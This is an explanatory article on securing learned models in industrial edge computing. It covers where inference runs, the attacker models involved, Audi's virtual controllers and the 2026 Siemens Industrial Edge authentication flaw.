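# Automated decisions at the industrial edge: security and oversight

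## Edge processing, industrial control and the basic terms of security

Edge processing is computing on or near the device that produces the data, whether or not that device also uses a remote service. Factories, dairies, power stations and waterworks use it to inspect products, monitor machines for wear and sometimes adjust the machines. Much of this work now runs on learned models, which are programs trained on examples instead of written as rules by an engineer. Processing data locally gives quick replies, sends less data across the network and lets a plant carry on when its internet link fails. It also puts valuable software, and decisions with physical effects, on small computers that are harder to guard, update and inspect than those in a data centre.

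### A valve, a sensor and a small computer

*On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance* (Mhapsekar, O'Shea and colleagues, 2026) describes a small edge system that monitors a rotary valve in a dairy pilot plant. Before the project, the plant replaced the valve every year whatever its condition. Now a small sensor board on top of the valve's rotor housing measures vibration in three directions about 3,400 times a second and condenses the readings into a few figures. Those figures go to a Jetson Nano, a single-board computer with 4 GB of memory inside the plant, where a model labels each record normal or anomalous. Monitoring therefore needs no cloud connection, and the raw process data can stay on site.

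The study is more useful as a description of an installation than as evidence that the installation works. No agreed measure existed for when such a valve is worn out, so the researchers labelled any record at or below a certain vibration strength as anomalous. The threshold fell near the middle of the data and put 45% of the records in the anomalous class. The best model then agreed with this rule on all 258 test records, which shows that a model can learn a one-line rule but very little about whether it can detect worn valves.

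Training and inference often happen in different places. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a body of examples. Inference runs the finished model on new data to get a prediction or decision. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, whose guidance on edge AI took effect in July 2026, defines edge AI by local inference and decision-making, and notes that organisations usually train the models centrally and then send them out. *MiLSD* (2026), a program that finds straight lines in camera images, is an extreme case. Its developers train it on a workstation with a graphics processor, convert its numbers to eight-bit integers and load the result onto a microcontroller that has 320 KB of working memory and does no training. The conversion, called quantisation, lets a model fit on a small device and run faster there.

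The split matters for security because a plant runs a file that someone else produced elsewhere, and hundreds of other machines may hold identical copies. Tampering with the file before release affects all of these machines, and anyone who extracts a copy from one device can study it for as long as they like.

### Local decisions, remote dependence

According to the Canadian Centre, most edge systems are hybrids that process data locally but rely on the cloud for model updates, coordination, monitoring or fallback.

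Boadu, Kyei and colleagues (2026), in *Seamless Deployment of Machine Learning Inference at the Far Edge*, used Amazon's Greengrass software to build a hybrid edge-cloud system for predicting machine failures. The system uses a gateway, a computer that connects local machines to a wider network and may process their data on the way. The gateway classifies every sensor reading locally. It alerts the cloud immediately if a reading looks abnormal and sends normal readings later in batched summaries. Traffic to the cloud fell from 63.6 KB to 7.2 KB for every 200 readings. A local decision took 0.09 milliseconds, compared with 23.1 milliseconds for a round trip to the cloud.

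A round trip in a real factory would probably take longer than those timings, because the "gateway" was a rented server in Amazon's cloud and the sensor data was synthetic. But even the slower figure is well under the 100 milliseconds that Boadu and colleagues give as the limit for a real-time safety response, so their experiment makes a better case for saving bandwidth than for saving time. They also designed the system to keep working when the connection drops, which is the third usual argument for edge processing, but they didn't test this. The Canadian Centre points out a drawback of working offline, which is that the device misses security patches and nobody is monitoring it.

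Here "edge" refers to processing near the data, but many security advisories use the word differently. *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, uses "edge devices" for equipment on the boundary of an organisation's network that outsiders can reach from the internet, such as firewalls, routers, load balancers and the gateways of virtual private networks (VPNs), which give remote staff an encrypted way in. The dairy's Jetson is an edge device only in the first sense, and an office firewall only in the second. The two senses can overlap, since a 2025 CISA alert also counted internet-facing industrial systems. To avoid confusion, perimeter equipment is called by its specific name here.

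### From the sensor to the business network

Operational technology (OT) refers to computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. The standard American reference on protecting it is the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) last revised in 2023. NIST began a further revision with its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026).

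The basic unit of industrial control is a loop. In a dairy that heats milk to a set temperature, for example, a sensor measures the milk's temperature and sends the reading to a controller. The controller is an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives equipment, usually a programmable logic controller (PLC). It compares the reading with the target and opens or closes a steam valve, the milk warms or cools, and the sensor measures it again. One cycle of a control loop can take from milliseconds to minutes. Operators follow the loop on a screen, where they can also change the target.

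Larger plants run many such loops under layers of supervision. The Purdue model, named after the university where it originated, sorts these layers into levels 0 to 5. In December 2025, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) used it in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* to show where learned models already run or might run. The table follows their scheme and adds the imagined dairy.

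| Level | What sits there | In the dairy | Uses for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Thermometer, steam valve | Source of data for models |
| 1 | Local controllers | PLC that holds the temperature | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one line or process | Operators' screen for the heating line | Early warning of equipment faults |
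| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Database of past readings from every line | Maintenance forecasts, advice to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Orders, accounts, planning | Language models and software agents, often working on exported plant data |

Pipelines and power grids spread the same levels over long distances. An outlying site has a remote terminal unit (RTU), which sends the site's state to a control centre and carries out the centre's commands. The control centre may collect data from each site every few seconds or every minute.

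Plants can also use the levels to plan their defences. NIST advises them to set their firewalls so that only neighbouring levels can communicate, which means that an office computer on level 4 should have no direct connection to a controller on level 1. Edge processing fits poorly into this scheme because it has no level of its own. NIST describes it as spread along the whole path from the data source to the cloud. A gateway beside a machine is physically located with the controllers, but its link to a cloud service can bypass the levels in between.

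Dangerous processes usually also have a separate safety system, with its own sensors and logic, that shuts equipment down or otherwise makes it safe when a reading crosses a fixed threshold. This is one form of fail-safe, a mechanism that brings equipment to a safe state without relying on the component that failed. Engineers traditionally kept safety systems physically separate from the ordinary controllers, though some modern designs connect the two.

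### Why plants put safety and uptime ahead of secrecy

Office security programmes conventionally rank confidentiality first, then integrity (nobody has altered the data), then availability. For plants, NIST ranks safety first, then availability, integrity and confidentiality, because failures there have physical consequences. The dairy loses very little if an outsider reads the temperature of the milk, but if the controller stops or holds the wrong temperature, the dairy loses the batch or sells milk that makes people ill.

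This order rules out practices that work well in offices. Restarting a computer may be unacceptable if a continuous process depends on it, and access controls must not hinder an operator who has to act in an emergency. NIST states that any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable.

Industrial equipment also stays in use longer than office computers, which last three to five years. NIST gives 10 to 15 years for industrial equipment and says that some systems pass 20. Patching is slow because the vendor and the plant both need to test each patch, and the plant has to schedule a stoppage days or weeks ahead. For the oldest systems, the vendor may have stopped issuing patches. Many systems also lack encryption, error logs or password protection, and some don't have the spare memory or computing power to add them.

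Changes in the production process can make a learned model that monitors a machine less accurate, a decline that CISA and ASD's ACSC call drift. A plant may therefore have to replace the model several times during the machine's life, and each replacement carries risk. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) treats rollback and recovery as part of deployment on industrial devices, because a bad update can disable a whole fleet.

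### Attack surface, trust boundary and audit trail

A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker could try to enter, influence or read it. The sensor board in the dairy study has a Bluetooth radio, a USB port and a memory card slot. It also senses vibration, which anyone standing beside the valve could create with a hammer.

Researchers disagree about whether local inference shrinks or enlarges the attack surface. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a review of 71 studies, argue that it narrows the surface to the device, since data no longer travels to remote servers. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, argue that it adds hardware that an attacker can get hold of. Both are right about a device with no network connection, which is closed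 to remote attackers but exposed to local ones. Most edge systems, however, are hybrids that keep a network connection and also expose their hardware, so the Oak Ridge view is the safer starting point for a plant.

A trust boundary is a line across which a system should not accept data or commands without a check. A PLC that receives a new target temperature over the plant network is at such a boundary, but it often accepts the value unchecked. CISA warned in February 2026 that many operators still use old industrial protocols without basic authentication, according to the news site MeriTalk. An attacker can then pose as a legitimate device or alter a message in transit. Secure versions of these protocols have existed for more than twenty years.

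Other boundaries are easier to miss. The gateway that Boadu and colleagues set up needs no open port for remote login and makes outgoing connections to Amazon's services. Data also comes in over those connections, because the gateway uses them to fetch its own software from cloud storage. A check on the incoming software protects the gateway, whichever side opened the connection.

An audit trail is a set of records from which a third party can reconstruct what a system received, decided and did. If the dairy's valve jammed a week after the model classified it as healthy, an investigator would want the vibration readings with their timestamps, the version of the model that processed them, its output, and a record of what the maintenance staff did next. Mhapsekar and colleagues removed the timestamps from their records before training, which does no harm in a training set, but an audit log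 needs them. CISA and ASD's ACSC caution that a robust record of AI-driven decisions can be difficult to produce, although regulations may require it.

### Four kinds of attacker

"Secure" means little until someone specifies against whom. Oesch and colleagues describe four attackers, in rough order of the access that each one needs:

- A1, query access: the attacker can choose what the sensors pick up and can see the outputs that the device normally gives. A visitor who taps the valve housing and watches for an alert has this much.
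- A2, software control: the attacker controls an application, a driver or the operating system, but not the protected part of the processor, if there is one. Malware on the Jetson would qualify.
- A3, a captured device: the attacker holds the device and can read its storage, connect to its debugging ports, measure its power use or electromagnetic emissions, and try to induce faults.
- A4, a laboratory: the attacker can also strip the packaging from a chip and place probes on its circuits.

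The four kinds of access do not form a strict ranking. Some faults that seem to need physical access can be triggered from software, and someone who steals a device does not automatically control the protected part of its processor. An attacker with only query access can still submit adversarial inputs, which are crafted to make the model err, and even perfect protection of the model's weights does not prevent this. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that about a third of the attack papers in their review dealt with such inputs, but none of the defence papers did.

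Oesch and colleagues also want any security claim to state the attacker's budget, which covers the number of queries or measurements, the time and equipment available, and the number of captured devices. A defence that withstands an attacker who has one captured device for an afternoon may fail against an attacker who has twenty for a month.

They treat supply-chain tampering and the theft of signing keys, which are used to prove that an update is genuine, as separate scenarios. This is a large exclusion for industry, because one server may update hundreds of devices, and an attacker who takes it over could gain software control of them all without going near any of them.

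Oesch and colleagues ask what an attacker can get from one device, what that enables against the others, and how defenders can detect unauthorised changes and recover. The Canadian Centre suggests that an organisation pick one real device and ask what it decides alone, which inputs influence it, what happens if it fails, and what the fallback is. Neither checklist covers whether an outsider could later establish why the system acted as it did, though the Canadian guidance does recommend tamper-resistant logs. In the jammed valve case, that question needs an answer even if nobody attacked the system. Three questions also cover this later explanation and apply equally to a sensor, a gateway and a cloud service: what can an attacker reach, who must trust whom, and what can anyone reconstruct afterwards?

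## Where the processing can sit: one safety camera in six arrangements

Where a plant runs a model largely determines what an attacker can reach, whom the plant has to trust and where the evidence ends up. In this section's hypothetical example, a camera looks down on a robot arm, a model examines each picture, and the robot's controller slows the arm when a person approaches. The model could run in a distant cloud, on the plant's own server, on a gateway beside the robot, in the controller or in the camera. In a sixth, hybrid arrangement, a local device makes the decisions while a cloud service retrains and monitors the model.

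### What the camera produces and what delay costs

The camera takes 30 greyscale pictures a second. Each has 1,920 by 1,200 pixels at one byte per pixel, so a picture is 2.3 MB and the stream is about 69 MB, or 553 megabits, per second. That is more than half the capacity of a gigabit network cable, so a second camera would overload it. A day of uncompressed video fills about 6 TB.

A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.16 m in 100 milliseconds and 0.48 m in 300. The plant has to add that distance to the gap at which the system reacts. Some of the delay is the same in every arrangement. Someone who steps into view just after one picture is taken may not be captured for another 33 ms, during which they walk 5 cm. Sending a picture over a gigabit cable takes another 18 ms, or 3 cm of walking. The model's computing time, the command to the controller and the arm's braking add further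 delay.

The plant also has to decide what the robot does when no answer arrives. In the safe design, the controller runs the arm at full speed only while it keeps receiving fresh "all clear" messages, and slows it when they stop. A broken link then slows production but doesn't endanger anyone. The waiting time still adds to the delay. If the controller waits through 100 ms of silence, the person gets another 0.16 m closer before the arm begins to slow. The imagined plant follows this rule in all six arrangements, and it also has a light curtain that stops the arm independently of the model.

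### The model in the cloud

All the video leaves the site. On a 100-megabit internet connection, a single picture takes 184 ms to send, and by then the camera has taken five more. Compressing the stream to 10 megabits per second means shrinking it 55-fold, which takes time and discards detail.

Physical distance adds little delay, because light covers 1,000 km of optical fibre in about 5 ms. A person walks less than 4 cm during the 23 ms round trip that Boadu and colleagues measured. However, their messages were small sensor readings, and a safety camera depends on the slowest reply, not the typical one. If a connection usually answers in 50 ms but occasionally takes 300 ms, a person can occasionally walk almost half a metre before the reply arrives. If the connection fails altogether, the robot stays slow until the connection returns.

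A cloud provider administers servers better than most plants do. Its full-time staff look after them in a guarded building and can patch them without waiting for a production stoppage. One copy of the model can serve every camera, so a correction reaches all of them at once. The model can also be far larger than one that fits on a small device. Records from all sites collect in one place, where an intruder who breaks into a camera can't erase them. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security points out that edge processing moves costs onto the plant, which has to pay for the devices, their energy and their upkeep. A small manufacturer with no security staff may well be safer with a good cloud provider than with twenty neglected computers of its own.

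The provider's administrators can change the model, and the provider holds the records. The plant can see those records only as its contract allows, so CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to write incident response and audit capabilities into that contract. They also warn that a central store of operational data would help an attacker plan a more precise attack on the plant.

The cloud suits the language models at Purdue levels 4 and 5 better than the predictive models nearer the equipment, because a delay of several seconds is acceptable for a maintenance schedule but not for a robot arm. CISA and ASD's ACSC caution that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants.

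### The model on a plant server

Here the video crosses the plant's internal network but not the internet. Ten cameras would produce 5.5 gigabits per second, which a modern plant network can carry if someone has planned for the load. The server can hold a large model and a graphics processor to run it. An internet failure doesn't affect the robots, but a failure of the server or the internal network slows them all at once. The plant's own IT department holds the records and can change the model.

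The carmaker Audi has moved more than monitoring software onto servers of this kind. It has moved the machine controllers.

### Audi's virtual controllers

A PLC is normally a box in a cabinet near the machine. Audi's platform, Edge Cloud 4 Production, replaces the box with a virtual PLC, a program that runs on a server and sends its commands to the robots over the network. *Building Audi's EC4P Platform for Shop Floor Virtualization* (Humphrey, 2026), a white paper that Audi partly sponsored, traces the first ideas to 2018. Audi's main motive was the cost of buying, powering and maintaining thousands of industrial PCs on its production lines.

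Audi began with work that could tolerate some delay. Its *Edge Cloud 4 Production* set July 2023 as the date for local servers to start running the screens that show workers which part to fit. The plan covered two of the 36 stages on the line at Böllinger Höfe, a small plant used for trials. Virtual controllers followed at axle assembly stations for an electric car. In March 2025 Audi announced the first virtual controllers with a certified safety function, in the body shop for a Lamborghini model at the same plant.

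By January 2026 the arrangement was in use in mass production. Audi (2026) reported that virtual controllers were running the body shop for the A5 and A6 at Neckarsulm, which had around 100 robots and produced several hundred car bodies a day. Running the workers' screens from the servers had also eliminated more than 1,000 industrial PCs.

Robots need their commands at exact intervals, so most of the engineering went into the network. Before the virtual controllers went live, ITPro's *Audi targets hyperconverged infrastructure gains to simplify vehicle production* gave the limits as 100 ms for production management software and 8 ms for controllers. Each firewall added 1 to 2 ms. In *Audi sets the pace for a next-level smart factory* (2025), an interview published by Cisco, the network supplier, Audi's engineers later gave a stricter limit of less than 1 ms from end to end for their robots.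 One such firewall would use up that whole allowance. To control which devices can communicate, Audi divides the network into many small segments, each with its own rules.

The robots use a protocol whose messages carry no internet address, so the routers in an ordinary company network can't forward them. Audi's network wraps each message in a second one that the routers can forward, and unwraps it at the other end. It also sends each message over two independent networks, so if one fails, the other copy still reaches the robot. This protects the line against a cut cable or a failed switch, but not against a faulty program, because both networks would deliver the same faulty commands.

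Audi calls the platform a cloud, and its project manager, Sven Müller, told Cisco it was a private one "on our own ground". According to Humphrey, the servers are in data centres 6 to 13 km from the factories, each serving several sites. Light crosses 13 km of fibre in less than a tenth of a millisecond, so the distance hardly affects the timing. But control has moved out of the factory building, though it remains within the company.

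The bigger change is who can alter a controller. Staff used to go to the machine and plug in a computer. Humphrey says the new platform lets them update software from any location, and that an operations centre in Germany will manage the platforms at Audi's plants worldwide. Siemens, which supplies the virtual controllers, advertises fully remote updates to a whole plant through its management service, the central software that installs, configures, updates and monitors a fleet of edge devices. Data Centre Solutions' *Broadcom teams with Audi* adds that updates to the workers' stations can run in parallel, so staff no longer have to fit them into the short breaks between shifts.

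Audi and Siemens both present centralisation as a security gain. The claim is reasonable, since fewer forgotten PCs remain on the line and patches arrive sooner. Central monitoring also makes some faults easier to find. ITPro reports that some industrial PCs froze seemingly at random during testing until the team traced the problem to a graphics driver that was slowly filling their memory.

But having to walk to the machine also hindered attackers. Someone who takes over the management service can now alter many controllers without entering any factory, and a flaw in that service puts all of them at risk. Humphrey acknowledges that a single failure has a "larger blast radius" on a consolidated platform, and Müller told Cisco that a big network with thousands of devices is potentially at high risk even inside a private cloud.

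Nobody has published figures showing whether the trade-off was worth it. Humphrey lists equipment availability and hardware costs among the project's measures of success but gives results for neither. The line's output of several hundred car bodies a day shows that virtual controllers can run it, but not whether it stops less often than it did with the old physical controllers.

Audi's virtual controllers also run conventional programs, so they are evidence about centralised control but not about learned models. At Neckarsulm, Audi already uses a learned vision model to find weld spatter on the underside of car bodies. The system marks the spatter with light, and a robot arm then grinds it off. Audi plans to move this system onto the platform, where the model would run alongside the controllers that drive robots, and an administrator with broad enough rights could change both. The Purdue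 levels don't describe this arrangement well, because a virtual PLC does the work of level 1 from a data centre that looks much more like level 3 or 4 on a network diagram.

### The model on a gateway

A gateway beside the robot receives the video over a few metres of cable and passes only its results to the rest of the plant. The robot cell keeps working if the plant network fails. If the gateway breaks, only the robot beside it slows down.

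The dairy's valve monitor is this type of installation, but it is much less demanding than the safety camera because it handles vibration readings and no machine reacts to its output.

Responsibility for a gateway is often unclear. Etmanski (2026), in *Edge Layer*, notes that both OT and IT staff use and administer this layer of the plant. To trace a change to the camera's model, an investigator may have to ask both departments, and perhaps the robot's supplier.

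The gateway has room to record every decision, but not all the video behind them. At 30 decisions a second, it makes 2.6 million a day. If each entry takes 100 bytes, a day's entries take about 260 MB, and a 1 TB drive would hold years of them. Raw video would fill the same drive in four hours. A sensible plant operator would keep the decisions and a few seconds of video around each alarm, and copy both to another machine, because a thief who takes the gateway also takes its records. A plant with twenty robots may also have twenty gateways to patch.

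### The model in the controller

If the model runs in the controller, the same device makes the decision and sends the command, so there is no link between the two that can fail. The video still has to reach the controller, and if that cable breaks, the arm slows.

CISA and ASD's ACSC report that some controllers run small models, but they don't name a site where this happens. A few temperature or current readings are also much less data than the camera's 69 MB of pictures a second. An ordinary PLC would probably need an extra processor to run the camera's model, because a control loop that has to finish within a few milliseconds can't wait for the model to process a picture.

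Updating the model is also awkward. According to ITPro, Audi had to wait for certification before it could use virtual controllers widely, because an entire automation zone could have lost its safety certificate if one controller was uncertified. A new model inside a safety-related controller could raise the same problem, which would give the plant a reason to keep the old model even after it had drifted.

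An automation engineer with the controller's programming software can change the model. So can an intruder on the plant network, if the controller accepts new programs without checking who sent them. Controllers can store few records, so the plant has to collect them in the site's database. If the connection to the database breaks, the robot keeps running, but the log may have a gap.

A plant can also keep its existing controllers and connect them to a separate model. Audi planned to test this arrangement in its Neckarsulm paint shop until summer 2026. The AI system is linked to the controllers that regulate temperature and air volume in a dryer, and it responds to small changes in line speed to save energy. Audi didn't state where the model runs. Keeping the existing controllers makes it easier to follow the advice of CISA and ASD's ACSC that any process using AI should be able to revert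 to conventional automation or manual control.

### The model in the camera

If the camera runs the model, it only has to send a short message for each picture. At 100 bytes per message, the traffic is 24 kilobits per second, about one part in 23,000 of the full stream. No pictures of workers need to leave the device. A failure elsewhere in the network does not affect the robot, as long as the wire from the camera to the controller is intact.

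The chip limits what can run inside the camera. MiLSD's microcontroller has 320 KB of working memory, about a seventh of what one of these pictures needs. Shrinking the picture to a third of its width and height would make it fit, but would leave little room for the model and reduce a distant person from 90 pixels tall to 30. Cameras can carry stronger chips, but speed matters as well as memory. A chip that takes 100 ms per picture adds 16 cm to the required separation, over five times the distance saved by not sending the picture along a cable. A fast server in another building can therefore react sooner than a slow camera above the robot. MiLSD is only a partial match for the safety camera, since it finds lines and not people.

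The manufacturer can usually change the model through a software update, and so can anyone who gains control of the update process. A camera with built-in AI may still connect to outside systems. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that some industrial devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to function, and the Canadian Centre notes that many edge devices arrive with cloud services switched on.

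This is the most private of the six arrangements, but it can leave an investigator with very little evidence. If the camera reports "no person" and deletes the picture, nobody can later check whether a person was there. The camera is also mounted where a visitor might reach it.

The Canadian Centre warns that a pattern placed in a camera's view can mislead a vision system without any break-in to the device, so a visitor may not need to touch the camera. The risk exists wherever the plant runs the model, because the camera captures the same image in each case.

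### Decisions on the device, retraining in the cloud

In the hybrid arrangement, the camera or gateway decides, so the reaction time is the same as in a purely local system. The cloud receives a sample of pictures, the decision log and reports on the device's health, and occasionally sends back a new model. One uncompressed picture a minute is 3.3 GB a day, compared with 6 TB for the whole stream.

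When the internet link fails, monitoring and updates stop, but the robot continues at full speed with the model it already has. The Canadian Centre recommends that devices store their monitoring data during an outage and forward it afterwards. This works as long as the storage lasts and nobody tampers with the data.

This gives the plant most of the cloud's advantages. Engineers can learn from mistakes at every site and send out a correction quickly. But a remote service can now replace the software that decides when a robot slows down, and one bad update could make every camera in the company worse at detecting people. Huq and Reyes's *Agentic Edge AI*, from the security company Trend Micro, recommends sending an update to less than 1% of the fleet first, watching for anomalies and keeping a cryptographically signed way to restore the previous version. A plant with twenty cameras is too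 small to update less than 1% of them, so it would do better to try the new model on a spare camera that no robot depends on.

The records are kept in two places and may not match. After an outage, the cloud's log may show that it released version 8 of the model on Monday, although the camera was still running version 7 on Wednesday. An investigator would need both logs, with synchronized clocks. The gateway system that Boadu and colleagues tested uses this arrangement.

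For this camera, only the cloud has a serious timing disadvantage. If the plant buys fast enough hardware, the reaction distances of the other five arrangements can be within a few centimetres of one another, so the choice between them depends more on who should be able to change the model and where the records should go. The examples in the table differ in strength as evidence. Audi's comes from a production line, the dairy's from a pilot plant, and the hybrid and in-camera examples from research.

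| Model runs in | What crosses the network | If the link fails | Who can change the model | Who holds the records | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | All video, over the internet | Robot slows until the link returns | Cloud provider, plant's account holders | Provider | Language models on exported plant data; no site named |
| Plant server | All video, inside the company | Internet: no effect. Internal network: all robots slow | Company IT staff, users of the management service | Company | Audi's virtual controllers, which run conventional programs |
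| Gateway | Video for a few metres, then results only | Plant network: no effect. Camera cable: one robot slows | OT staff, IT staff, perhaps a supplier | Gateway, unless copied elsewhere | Dairy pilot plant, for vibration |
| Controller | Video to the controller, then results only | Camera cable: one robot slows. Plant network: gaps in the log | Automation engineers | Site database | Small models in some PLCs; no site named |
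| Camera | A short message per picture | Plant network: no effect. Wire to controller: one robot slows | Usually the manufacturer | Camera, if anyone | MiLSD, a research program that finds lines |
| Device, with cloud support | Samples and logs out, new models in | Robot continues; updates and monitoring stop | Whoever runs the cloud service | Device and cloud, in part each | Greengrass experiment with synthetic data |

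### How common each arrangement is

There seems to be no reliable count of where industrial models run, though surveys measure related things. Bitkom's *Industrie 4.0* (2026), from the German digital industry's trade association, covers 555 manufacturers with at least 100 employees. Of these, 40% use AI in production and another 38% plan to. Only 6% use what the survey calls physical AI, which lets machines or robots carry out physical tasks on their own. It appears that 31% use edge computing and another 34% plan to, but a company can use edge computing without running any learned model on it. The figures come from telephone interviews with managers in February and March 2026, and Rückert (2026), in *Industrie 4.0*, puts the margin of error at 4 percentage points.

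The result depends heavily on which companies the survey includes. Bitkom's *Industrielle KI am Standort Deutschland skalieren* (2026) states that only 20% of companies that use AI do so in production. That is half the share in the survey of manufacturers, even though this figure excludes companies that don't use AI.

Figures for the whole European Union are broader still. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports data from Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, showing that 20% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021. The most common use was analysing written language, which has little to do with machines. Paid cloud services are more widespread, at 52.7% of businesses in 2025 according to The Brussels Times' *EU cloud computing use surges, adoption triples in a decade*, but that figure includes ordinary online software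 and data storage.

A better survey would need to ask where the computer is and who administers it, because the labels "edge" and "cloud" don't show either. Audi's platform has both words in its name, and a manager there could truthfully choose either answer.

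## Central management of edge devices: the Siemens flaw of 2026 and the Verkada breach

As at Audi, whoever controls a management service can change every device in the fleet. Siemens Industrial Edge is a well-documented example of a centrally managed platform because its manuals are public and Siemens disclosed two flaws in 2026, a serious one in the software on the devices and a lesser one in the management service.

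### How Siemens Industrial Edge runs a fleet

Industrial Edge has three layers. The Hub, which Siemens runs, is an online catalogue of apps and system software. Industrial Edge Management can run on a plant's own network or be used as a cloud service. The devices are industrial PCs, operator panels and other small computers near the machines. One management installation can handle up to 1,000 of them, according to Siemens' security manual, *Industrial Edge* (2020). The manual is six years old, so some of the details below have probably changed.

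Enrolment sets which management service a new device accepts commands from. In the 2020 procedure, an operator carried a configuration file to the device on a USB stick. The file held unencrypted details of the plant's network. Siemens listed file encryption and a manufacturer's certificate to prove each device's origin as "planned" improvements. Without the certificate, the plant relied mainly on its own employee having plugged the stick into the right device.

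Staff log in to the management service with a username and password, and their roles determine what they can do. To allow remote access, each device opens an outgoing connection to a relay server inside the management service. Staff can reach the device through that connection even if a firewall blocks incoming traffic, and so can an intruder who gets past the relay's login.

Apps and firmware updates also go through the management service, but a separate app handles the learned models. According to Siemens' *AI Asset Manager*, this app distributes models to many devices, can start or stop them remotely, and raises an alert if a model or its data behaves unexpectedly.

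According to the 2020 manual, the management service and the devices "must not be operated in zero trust networks", where a machine is not trusted merely because it is inside the network. The design therefore relied on the plant to keep outsiders off its network. If a login check fails, the network's own defences are the only protection left.

### A model's route to the machine

Siemens' *AI Suite on Industrial Edge* gives the example of an electronics factory where cameras inspect assembled circuit boards. Microsoft describes how such a factory could train its models in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Together they give the whole route of an update:

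1. The inspection stations send pictures and results to cloud storage, and data scientists use them to retrain the model.
2. An automated process tests the new model, packages it and labels it with its creation date and the version of the training data.
3. The cloud notifies the AI Asset Manager in the plant. The manager checks whether the devices are ready and requests the model. The cloud replies with a download link that carries its own permission, and the manager fetches the package.
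4. The manager sends the package to the inference server, the program that runs models on each device.
5. The model passes or fails each board, and the result goes to a screen, a quality database or a controller.

The update or its results cross a trust boundary at every step.

| Boundary | What crosses it | Main check | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station to cloud storage | Pictures and results | Access permissions | Misleading pictures from a genuine camera |
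| Training to packaging | New model | Automated tests | A model that fails only on inputs nobody tested |
| Cloud to plant | Model package | The manager's registration with the cloud, and the link | A package from an intruder in the training system |
| Manager to device | Package, start and stop commands | Logins and roles | Commands from someone using an administrator's account |
| Device to controller | Results or new settings | Read-only access by default | Bad settings, if the plant has allowed writing |

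The package contains code as well as the model's weights. Siemens' *Packaging ML models for deployment on the AI Inference Server* explains that it is built from components written in Python, a general-purpose programming language, including the code that prepares the data. Anyone who can get a package accepted can therefore run a program on the device. Industrial Edge limits each app to the privileges an operator approved when installing it. But a new model runs inside an app that is already installed, so it presumably inherits that app's privileges without a new approval.

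Siemens signs its own apps and the software that starts the device, while customers are responsible for the security of the apps they write. For partial updates, which contain only the files that changed, the packaging guide tells users to make sure both the old and new packages come from a trusted source. The tool that builds the update compares checksums, which show that a file has changed but not who changed it.

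Partial updates also complicate the audit trail. They can't delete anything, so if developers drop a file in version 1.1, it stays on any device updated from version 1.0. As a result, two devices can both report version 1.1 but hold different files.

### CVE-2025-40805

On 13 January 2026 Siemens disclosed a flaw in its edge devices, catalogued as CVE-2025-40805 and given the maximum severity score of 10.0. Some of the programming interfaces through which the devices receive requests from other software did not properly check who was sending the requests. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-40805* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, a remote attacker without a login could impersonate a legitimate user, but only after learning that user's identity.

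That condition probably offers little protection. The entry doesn't define "identity", but if it means a username or an email address, many colleagues and suppliers would know it. Siemens rates the attack as low in complexity and requiring no special conditions.

A score of 10.0 reflects how easy an attack would be and how much damage it could do, not whether anyone has carried it out. GCVE's *CVE-2025-40805* (2026) reproduces CISA's assessment from the day of disclosure, in which CISA recorded no known exploitation. CISA also judged that attackers could automate the attack and that success would give them total control of the affected software. An assessment made that early can't rule out later attacks on unpatched devices.

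The flaw affected products across the Industrial Edge range:

| Product | First fixed version |
|---|---|
| Virtual and cloud devices, and the version for customers' own hardware | V1.24.2 |
| SCALANCE LPE9413 and LPE9433 | V2.2 |
| SIMATIC and SIPLUS operator panels in the Unified Comfort and Comfort Pro lines | V21 |
| SIMATIC IOT2050 | V1.25.1 |
| Seven SIMATIC industrial PCs | V3.1 |
| SIMATIC Automation Workstation, 19 and 24 inch | V1.3 |
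| Industrial Edge Device Kit V1.24 and V1.25 | V1.24.2 and V1.25.1 |
| Industrial Edge Device Kit V1.5 to V1.23 | No fix planned |

Siemens had most of the fixes ready when it disclosed the flaw, but not the one for the Automation Workstations. CISA's *Siemens Industrial Edge Devices* (2026), issued the next day, listed every version of the workstations as vulnerable. Siemens added the fix on 12 May, 119 days after disclosure.

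The consequences would depend on the impersonated user's permissions and on what the device was doing. Siemens lists a virtual PLC among the apps that can run on Industrial Edge, and other apps can write to controllers if the plant permits it. An intruder could steal or falsify data on a device that only collects vibration readings, and with an administrator's identity might be able to stop a machine controlled by a virtual PLC.

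### One kit in many manufacturers' devices

The flaw spread beyond Siemens' own products through the Device Kit, shown in the last two rows of the table. Other manufacturers build the kit into computers they sell under their own names. According to Siemens' developer guide, *Industrial Edge*, these device builders develop and test the device, integrate Siemens' software, and then support and maintain the product. Weidmüller was the first outside manufacturer to join, though Siemens' advisory on the kit doesn't list any builder's products as affected.

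The kit saves manufacturers from writing their own enrolment, networking and management software, but a mistake in the kit ends up in every device built with it. A plant that bought from two manufacturers to avoid depending on one may find the same faulty login check in both devices.

Repairs also take longer, because Siemens has to fix the kit, the builder has to integrate and test the new version, and the plant has to find a time to install it. The plant may not know it is affected, because the advisory lists versions of the kit, while the plant knows the device by the builder's name and model number. Siemens' *Authorization Bypass Vulnerability in Industrial Edge Device Kit* (2026) tells users to consult the advisory for their device, which helps only if the builder has published one.

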